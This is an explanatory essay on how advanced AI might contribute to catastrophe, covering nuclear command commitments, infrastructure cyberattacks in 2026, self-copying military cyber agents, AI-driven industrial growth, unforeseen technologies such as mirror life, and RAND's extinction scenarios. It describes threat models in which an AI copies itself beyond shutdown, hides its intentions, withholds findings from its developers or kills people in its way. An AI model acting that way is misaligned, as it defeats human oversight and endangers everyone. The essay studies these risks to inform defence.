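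The promises also differ in how much they cover. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which seems to include the assessment a leader receives. The American government made a similar promise again in May 2026. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's joint statement in 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia says that human judgment plays a decisive role, but it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them.

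Leaders could have a reason to break such promises. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. If an enemy believes that a leader might hesitate to retaliate, a machine that retaliates automatically looks like a stronger deterrent. But automating retaliation would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

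### Diplomacy in 2026

Efforts to limit nuclear weapons went badly in 2026. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February without a successor. In May a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus.

The United States and China made some progress on AI. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

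Bessent's remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A broader deal looks difficult because, at the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

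Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. Kimball also proposes automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and an end to plans that call for prompt retaliation. Abandoning those plans would give leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false, whether or not AI was involved.

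Perry World House thinks that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than traditional arms control. Much military AI comes from private companies, so some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

Checking compliance would be harder. Fujimoto and Benz describe an earlier treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do, so governments that promised to keep humans in control would still need a way to prove to each other that they had done so.

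## Could an AI damage the climate or the infrastructure that keeps people alive?

An AI might harm people by damaging the climate or the supplies of clean water, food or electricity they depend on. There are three published scenarios of this kind. An AI could deliberately overheat the planet, help make essential services fail together, or direct so much industrial growth that people ran short of land and resources.

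### Deliberate overheating

Vermeer's team at RAND studied climate change alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change alone, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. This finding is only about extinction, and a great many people might still die.

The team was more worried about greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. It concluded that releasing them on an industrial scale could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. RAND's researchers call this malicious geoengineering (geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes them describing it as "a true extinction threat".

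That conclusion is about the gases, and the researchers admit that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". They think the AI would at least have to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing and hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. They also think it would need extinction as its objective, because they don't believe anybody could do this by accident.

The scale is a serious obstacle for an AI without a body. It would have to take over factories or pay people to run them, and keep them supplied, probably for years. Suppliers, workers and inspectors could all ask what the product was for. An AI that already managed much of the chemical industry would find this easier, so the scenario depends heavily on how much authority people had delegated to it.

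Hiding the release would also be hard, because long-lived gases mix through the whole atmosphere, and an AI would have to fool the independent instruments that scientists in many countries use to measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned ozone-damaging chemical had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The rise had gone unreported for about six years, which would be far too long in an emergency, but the release RAND imagines would be much larger and so easier to notice.

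The oceans absorb heat slowly, so the warming would probably build up over years or decades. People could try to offset some of it by reflecting sunlight, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did when it cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. But nobody has tried this on nearly the necessary scale, and the gases would stay in the air after production stopped. The best time to intervene would be while the factories were still being set up.

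### Shared weaknesses and cascades

Infrastructure can fail much faster than the climate. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways several services can fail at once. In a common-mode failure, the services share a weakness, such as the same faulty software. In a cascade, one failure causes another, such as when a blackout stops the pumps that supply a town's water. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that simultaneous failures alone don't prove a cascade.

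Suppose ten towns each have a water plant with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the plants are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, which is almost zero. If they all run the same control software and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence can make simultaneous disasters more likely without changing the average loss. An official who looked only at the average would miss this difference, which matters because a town whose plant fails can borrow water only from neighbours that still have some.

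Cascades depend on how many further failures each failure causes. If that number averages $r$, and $r$ is below 1, the expected total from a single initial failure is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The total is 2 if $r$ is 0.5, and 10 if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until they reach a barrier or run out of services to disrupt. Real networks are less uniform, but the formula shows why a modest increase in dependence can lead to many more failures.

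AI could increase either danger without anyone intending harm. Hundreds of utilities might buy the same model and make the same mistakes, or automated systems might react to one another faster than their operators could follow. AI could also reduce both dangers by spotting faults early and helping staff to respond.

### Attacks on water and power in 2026

Hackers attacked American water systems in July 2026. *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026) reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and others elsewhere. News From The States later put the number of states at 12 or more in *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for New Hampshire’s water suppliers* (2026), and reported that the American government had tentatively blamed Iran. This looks more like a common weakness than a cascade, because the attackers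 targeted many separate systems.

The harm was limited. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, but an official said all were operating safely (AP, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026).

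It is less clear how much AI contributed to the water attacks. On 17 August, CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) said there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI. Two days later, American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools against industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and other machinery. The agencies called this "an active threat" that could have cascading effects (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026).

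Experts quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) said that AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses, but doesn't fundamentally change how they break in. Sabin also cites a report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the country's wider electricity supply.

In early July, attackers used AI agents based on open-source software to break into at least seven energy companies and a nuclear safety regulator, according to CBINEWS. They stole data and login details. Stealing data from a power company is much easier than causing a blackout, but it may be a step towards one.

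The cybersecurity company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). In 2,520 attempts, Frenos gave the models information about possible targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36% of the time and the best American one 5%.

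Nobody carried out these plans, so the test can't show how many would have worked against real equipment and alert staff. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its researchers think better tools could have raised the scores. The result for downloadable models matters because their developers can't withdraw them once people have copies.

### Autonomous cyber weapons

People carried out all of those attacks. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry that armed forces could build AI agents to plan and carry out cyberattacks, then lose control of them. They argue that this could happen long before superintelligence.

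Dubber and Lazar argue that a state might build such an agent to coerce an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An agent that retaliated automatically could also deter attacks, which might appeal to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect rivals to rush these agents into service before testing them properly.

Dubber and Lazar then argue that a runaway agent would be harder to stop than a runaway robot, because a robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, while software can copy itself. If copies were spread across the world's networks, shutting down one data centre would not be enough. They think removing every copy might require rebuilding parts of the global telecommunications system.

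When they wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest part of the technology. The 2026 incidents with AI agents suggest that this part has since improved, although none of those agents spread around the world. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested copying more directly. According to CBINEWS, they used a public 2025 model to build a program that spread through a test network by itself and adapted to the weaknesses it found. However, a test network is far smaller and simpler than the internet.

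Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without human supervision. They reply that computer networks follow standard rules, which makes them easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs with no ability to adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. This is good evidence that software can do great damage without being clever, but both outbreaks ended and the affected companies mostly recovered.

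Another objection is that large AI models would be easy to spot when they copied themselves. Dubber and Lazar respond that several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes went unnoticed for too long. They concede that running one model across many scattered computers would be slow and difficult, but regard this as an engineering problem. The problem is still substantial, because an agent that has to wait for its scattered parts may be too slow to outmanoeuvre defenders.

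The last objection is that governments could ban such weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because software is cheap and easy to copy, and a state can't show inspectors its methods of attack without making them useless. They prefer to limit the spread of these agents, improve AI defences and make infrastructure less vulnerable. For example, utilities should keep manual controls and paper records, and separate their networks so that an intruder in a water plant can't reach the power grid.

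Even if the whole argument is right, the catastrophe it describes would not necessarily be existential. Dubber and Lazar's definition of catastrophe includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, from which the affected countries recovered.

### What real outages show

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how quickly failures can cascade through a power grid. An expert panel set up by Europe's grid operators found no single cause (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). Problems with controlling voltage combined with several other factors, power stations disconnected one after another, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation.

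The blackout also stopped trains and card payments, and cut internet traffic to 17% of its usual level. At least eight deaths may have been linked to it, including those of three members of one family who apparently died from generator fumes.

But the cascade stopped near the French border, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Hospitals used their generators. Power came back within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, with help from the French and Moroccan grids and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside electricity. Chile also recovered quickly from a February 2025 blackout that affected more than 90% of its people, and about 94% of households had power again by the next day.

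Neither was an attack, and an intruder might try to disrupt the recovery. The closest precedent is the December 2015 attack in Ukraine, when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. That supports Dubber and Lazar's advice about manual controls, though the controls would help only if utilities still had enough people who knew how to use them.

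Recovery can be slower. When much of Sumatra lost power in May 2026, some areas of Aceh got it back and then lost it again the next day, and a water shortage followed. In Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Maria in 2017, the last customers waited about 11 months for electricity. Researchers estimated almost 3,000 more deaths than normal in the six months after the storm, out of a population of more than three million. The storm itself caused some of these deaths. Most people survived, but Puerto Rico received food, fuel and equipment from outside.

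A worldwide failure would be much worse because there would be no unaffected region to send help. Farms need fuel and fertiliser, and cities need constant deliveries of food. The world stores enough grain for several months, but it would do little good if nobody could transport it. Power, water, food deliveries and communications have never failed everywhere for months, so we can't estimate from the short outages above how many people would die. Those outages do suggest that starting a cascade would be far from enough, and that an attacker would also have to overcome the barriers between many separate grids and then prevent repairs for months.

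People would notice a large outage immediately, but finding the cause could take much longer, particularly if the failure had also cut off communications or several automated systems had contributed. An intruder could also be present for months before anything went wrong, and that would be the best time to remove it. *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a warning from more than 100 organisations that attacks could accelerate faster than defenders can respond. Utilities often lack the money and staff to keep up, and they can't always switch equipment off to update it.

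### Industrial growth as a side effect

An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable without meaning people any harm. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that turns more and more of the world into factories because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He calls this "infrastructure profusion". The same thing could happen with a more sensible goal, such as proving theorems, if having more computers always helped the AI achieve it.

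Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an optimisation process ranks possible actions by some criterion. If that criterion doesn't take proper account of what people need, an action that harms them may still rank highest. For example, a factory planner that counted only output would give no weight to keeping a wheat field for food.

The AI would need control over a great deal of industry and enough robots or human workers to expand it. People would also have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. If they resisted, the AI might harm them deliberately rather than as a side effect. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI at first builds its factories and solar panels around people, then kills nearly everyone because they are in the way.

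Heat sets one limit on this growth. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. If $S$ is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, $W$ is the extra heat from industry, and the average surface temperature is now 288 kelvin (15°C), the new temperature is roughly

$$T = 288\left(1 + \frac{W}{S}\right)^{1/4}.$$

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. The heat from that energy use directly warms the planet by about 0.01°C, far less than greenhouse gases do. If waste heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, the formula gives 0.7°C of warming. At 10% it gives 6.9°C, roughly the difference between the last ice age and today. The real figures would probably be two or three times as high, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

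How soon this could happen depends almost entirely on the rate of growth.

| Annual growth in energy use | Years until waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, close to the recent rate | 208 | 324 |
| 30% | 16 | 24 |
| 100% | 6 | 9 |

Solar power would avoid much of this heating because it uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway, but it takes up land. If solar farms averaged 20 watts per square metre, covering all the land on Earth would supply about 150 times as much energy as people use today. Covering a third of it, an area about equal to the world's farmland, would supply about 50 times today's use. If industry's energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach that level in about 15 years. Industry could build solar farms in deserts first, but mines, factories and data centres would need space and water too.

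### Would physical limits stop it?

The obvious objection is that nothing physical can grow this fast for long. Each doubling would require twice as many mines, power stations and factories, and people or machines would have to build them. The world economy has never grown at anywhere near 30% a year. Kelly's point that thinking can't replace experiments applies to construction too, because even a brilliantly designed mine still has to be dug.

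This is a good reason to doubt the shortest times in the table, but a weaker reason to expect growth to stop before people suffer. Robots that could build more robots might remove the shortage of labour that has limited growth in the past. Machines don't eat, so an industrial system could keep running after it had taken over the farmland. Heat would eventually be a problem for computers too, but machines in cooled buildings could tolerate a climate that ruined harvests.

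Physical limits could also lead an AI to move its industry into space, where there is more sunlight and no farmland to destroy. That would reduce the danger only if the AI moved before doing too much damage on Earth. An AI that cared only about output might use the Earth first because materials and factories were already here.

Growth on this scale would be easy to notice, because satellites would show the new mines and solar farms and electricity use would rise every year. Stopping it would be harder if the same industry were making people rich. Scientists have warned about carbon dioxide for decades, and emissions are still high even though people control the power stations. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how competition can make stopping difficult. Each company or country may reasonably fear falling behind if it slows down alone, even when everyone would be safer if they all slowed down.

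At first, governments could use ordinary rules on land, pollution and energy, and they would have years to do so unless growth was extraordinarily fast. But this would work only while people still controlled the machines and the institutions that enforced the rules.

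## Could an AI discover dangers that nobody has foreseen?

Pandemics, nuclear war and blackouts worried people long before AI did, and governments have at least some defences against them. A superintelligence might also discover a danger that nobody has foreseen, and securing the known hazards would not necessarily protect against it.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is mainly luck, because inventors often can't tell a ball's colour before drawing it.

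Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of a near miss. They require materials that are very hard to produce, which is one reason only nine countries have them. He asks what would have happened if physicists had instead found a way for anybody to make such a weapon at home from ordinary materials. They could not have ruled this out before doing the research. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people would now have both the wish and the means.

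Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to do great harm. Leaving it might require close surveillance of everyone, which would itself be dangerous.

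Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He also sets the threshold for devastation well below an existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would count, as would a fall of more than half in economic output lasting over ten years.

A superintelligence would draw from the urn faster. If each major invention has an independent chance $q$ of being a black ball, the chance of at least one among $n$ inventions is

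$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000 and there are 100 major inventions a year (both figures are only illustrative), the chance of at least one black ball is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a century. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if companies keep scaling it up. At that pace, the chance would reach 63% in ten years. Black balls wouldn't make up a larger share of inventions, but people would have a tenth of the time to prepare for one.

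Nobody knows whether there is a cheap and simple way to destroy the world. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls such a method a "recipe for ruin" and treats its existence as a question about physics and human technology, separate from AI. His example comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which an imaginary kind of ice freezes all the water it touches, including the oceans. Some people reply that if such ice were possible, it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because few of the possible arrangements of matter have ever occurred by chance, and a designer could aim for one that hasn't.

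Nielsen's closest natural precedent is from about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes began to release large amounts of oxygen and probably poisoned much of the life around them. That happened very slowly, and life survived. People have little except intuition to go on for anything faster. Nielsen suspects that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, while an acquaintance whom he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely, and neither can prove their view to the other.

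### Knowledge that anyone can use

A black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would be dangerous in human hands, so Nielsen worries about superintelligence even if it stays under control. People can't learn how the world works without also learning things that can be used for harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and computer chips, but also to nuclear weapons.

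Nielsen lists four hopes, at least one of which must hold for humanity to be safe from recipes for ruin: that no such recipe exists, that a superintelligence couldn't find one, that safeguards would keep it from people, or that nobody who got it would be willing and able to use it. He strongly doubts all four, especially the hope about safeguards, because once one company knows how to build a safe superintelligence, others can use the same ideas to build an unsafe one.

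For this reason, Nielsen criticises some of the work on making AI obey its developers. This work reduces the risk of losing control of AI, but it also makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous knowledge. He thinks researchers should do more to stop dangerous technologies from becoming easy to develop.

Nielsen is right that obedient AI would not be enough, but who has the knowledge still matters a great deal. A recipe for ruin in one well-guarded laboratory would be much less dangerous than the same recipe on the internet. An AI that reliably refused to reveal it could delay its spread, and a reliably helpful AI could use that time to look for a defence.

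The sceptical reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that people usually deal with new dangers as they appear. For example, governments protected the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol after scientists found the damage. He expects this approach to keep working for a while, but it requires warning signs and time to act on them. Experts can miss even an imminent breakthrough. Admiral William Leahy, one of America's most senior military officers, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

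### Mirror life

Scientists can sometimes recognise a potentially catastrophic technology before anyone develops it. Mirror life, for example, would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has created it, but scientists have warned that it could pose catastrophic risks to human health and ecosystems, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, RAND, 2026).

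The main warning came in December 2024, when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for broad discussion of what to do. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years. Some of the group had worked towards making mirror cells, helped by a $3 million American government grant in 2019. They now recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance" (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

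The American National Academies have since held a workshop on mirror life research, its possible benefits and how to govern it, and published the proceedings in 2026. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start work on legislation, treaties and international engagement at the same time, because all of these take years. It treats countermeasures and resilience only as limited fallbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for resilience over restriction therefore doesn't suit every danger.

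*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds. Experts broadly agree that nobody should create it, but research on individual mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide where to stop.

Mirror life is an encouraging precedent because specialists recognised a possible catastrophe at least a decade early, and some gave up their own work to prevent it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, since few people had the skills to pursue the technology and several of them helped to write the warning. A danger that anybody with a capable AI could create would be much harder to prevent by agreement among scientists. Faster research could also shorten the estimated 10 to 30 years before mirror life could be created.

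### What AI found in 2026

People identified the danger of mirror life, but AI can also find weaknesses that human experts have missed. The clearest evidence comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

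On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics behind these methods, so they have been there from the start.

The companies told the American government first, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to such standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

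These weaknesses surprised people, but cryptographers had always known that such flaws were possible, which is why they trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. A flaw in a cipher also harms nobody until somebody exploits it. Attackers could do very serious harm if they used one to get into banks or power companies, but the discoveries don't show that an AI could find a new way to kill people.

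These findings show that years of expert scrutiny can leave important things undiscovered. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that others could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI point out in their statement that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research, so secrecy may give defenders only limited time.

### Mathematics and experiments

An AI can find a mathematical flaw and often confirm it by computation alone. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is very easy to check. For example, anyone with the code can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results may require a formal proof that software can verify, and human experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

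Physical hazards are different because, as Kelly argued, thinking can't replace experiments. Nielsen adds that even a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would not reveal how the human body works, because the body results from a long history of accidents, and people have to look to learn what those accidents produced. The same is true of the climate and human psychology.

In fields where people already have an accurate theory and the relevant facts, an AI could get much further by thinking. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, was an entirely new idea that people found in mathematics they already had. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to find many such surprises in existing theories, including theories of matter. Finding them may be difficult even for familiar substances. In 2023, he knew of nobody who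 had derived the equations for flowing water from the basic equation of quantum mechanics, although physicists had been using that equation to study water for 20 years.

An AI might therefore suspect a physical hazard long before anybody could confirm it, as the scientists who warned about mirror life did. An attacker who wanted to confirm it would need equipment, time and probably helpers, and other people might notice. But the same uncertainty means defenders may have to give up useful research because of a danger that doesn't exist.

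Physical hazards can be harder to remedy, too. Companies can replace a broken cipher by updating their software, although messages already copied may remain exposed. A new pathogen might have no comparable fix.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think it is a mistake to demand to know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The person can't predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose in the same way to a superintelligence that wants the resources people need.

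Chess players have a formula for such predictions. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and an advantage of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula includes nothing about how either side will play.

However, the ratings are based on finished games, and humanity has never competed against a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with control of nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power stations. A chess program with only its king left could not win, however well it played. The analogy therefore assumes that an AI's greater intelligence could overcome its lack of resources, which most sceptics doubt. But this disadvantage could shrink, since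 people may gradually give an AI control of their equipment.

Critics also object that nobody can test the prediction. Adam Becker, who reviewed the book for *The Atlantic*, thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. If somebody finds a defence against one kind of attack, the pair can always answer that a superintelligence would think of another. Nielsen argues more generally that if people can describe a pathway in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to think of it, so we can infer little about what a superintelligence could do from a lack of detailed examples. He considers the arguments on both sides weak, mainly because the question is so hard.

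Researchers can test parts of the claim, though. They can check whether AI finds attacks that experts have missed, as it has in cryptography. They can also test how large a handicap a more capable AI can overcome against a weaker opponent. Such tests couldn't settle what would happen in a conflict with all of humanity, but if AI repeatedly did poorly on them, that would be a reason to doubt the chess analogy.

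### Physical limits and things nobody can conceive of

The political scientist James Fearon is frustrated by arguments in which an AI can do anything. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, somebody suggests that an AI could hack into a country's nuclear command system. Fearon replies that governments could isolate the system from outside networks. The other person then says that the AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon argues that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defences, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary.

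Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't travel faster than light. It couldn't predict where a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information. It also couldn't predict with certainty whether two countries would be at war in a particular year. Even if it produced a brilliant weapon design, building the weapon would require factories, solutions to production problems and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

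Nanotechnology is a common example in these debates. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that such machines could not work, because their "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms accurately. Drexler replied that his designs needed no fingers of this kind, and that living cells already contain molecular machines. Nobody has built the machines Drexler described.

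That is a good reason to be sceptical of any scenario that depends on them, but it shows only that one proposed technology is difficult. The obstacles Fearon describes are also greatest for weapons that require a lot of industry, so they would protect us much less against a true recipe for ruin, which is cheap and simple by definition.

Fearon also doubts that anybody can usefully define superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something we can't currently conceive of. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

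That is true, but it only partly answers Fearon, who asked how governments could plan for something so vague. He said he had no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves threaten global security. The example of viruses also doesn't show which of the many dangers we can't imagine are real.

Still, people can sometimes protect themselves from a danger they don't understand. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began requiring travellers from places with plague to spend a month in isolation before entering. Scientists identified the microbe that causes the disease more than 500 years later.

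### Whether to publish a warning

People who discover a new danger have to decide how much to reveal. Nielsen points out that the most convincing argument for an existential risk would be a detailed account of how to cause the catastrophe, but that such an account would create the risk. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. But a strong warning can also prevent a disaster by persuading people to act differently.

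Even a vague remark can be harmful. In the 1970s the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that nuclear weapons could be much simpler than people thought, but would not say how. After McPhee published the remarks, at least two people produced plausible designs of their own, according to Nielsen. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the necessary material is still hard to obtain.

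A rough way to assess a warning is to compare how long defenders and attackers would each need after it. Suppose that attackers would need 24 months to find a flaw without any hints, and that defenders would need six months to protect themselves but would have no reason to start without a warning. If a brief warning reduced the attackers' time to 12 months, the defenders would still finish first, but if a full description reduced it to one month, the defenders would be exposed for five months.

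A brief warning is enough for the December discoveries because companies can move to new cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. The scientists who warned about mirror life had more reason to explain the danger, because they needed to persuade colleagues to abandon a line of research and expected that nobody could create the organisms for at least ten years.

All of these choices depend on people controlling the discovery. An AI working against its developers could keep a dangerous finding to itself, leaving them with no warning to publish.

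Vague warnings also have drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled financial markets. When somebody keeps the details secret, outsiders struggle to tell whether that person is being careful or has no evidence. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that people who fear disaster never describe convincingly how it would happen. He understands the frustration, but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. Independent experts could examine the details in confidence and say publicly whether the danger is real, but each additional expert might leak the details.

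## Could any of these pathways kill everyone?

People live in almost every environment on Earth, so a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed nearly everyone everywhere and left the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. Past disasters have fallen far short of that. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics following European colonisation killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet tens of millions of indigenous people live there today. Newer evidence suggests that the Toba supervolcano eruption 74,000 years ago came nowhere near wiping out humanity, though some scientists once thought it almost had.

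### RAND's three scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could do what those disasters didn't. Vermeer described the work in Scientific American the same month. The three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, say they began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and they tried to disprove it.

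The researchers chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard all three as existential risks. They counted only the death of every human being, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. This made the question more manageable because nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, while the numbers of warheads and people are roughly known.

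| Scenario | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction | Too few weapons for so many scattered people |
| Pandemic | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, but can't rule it out | Communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate overheating | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Secretly running a huge manufacturing effort |

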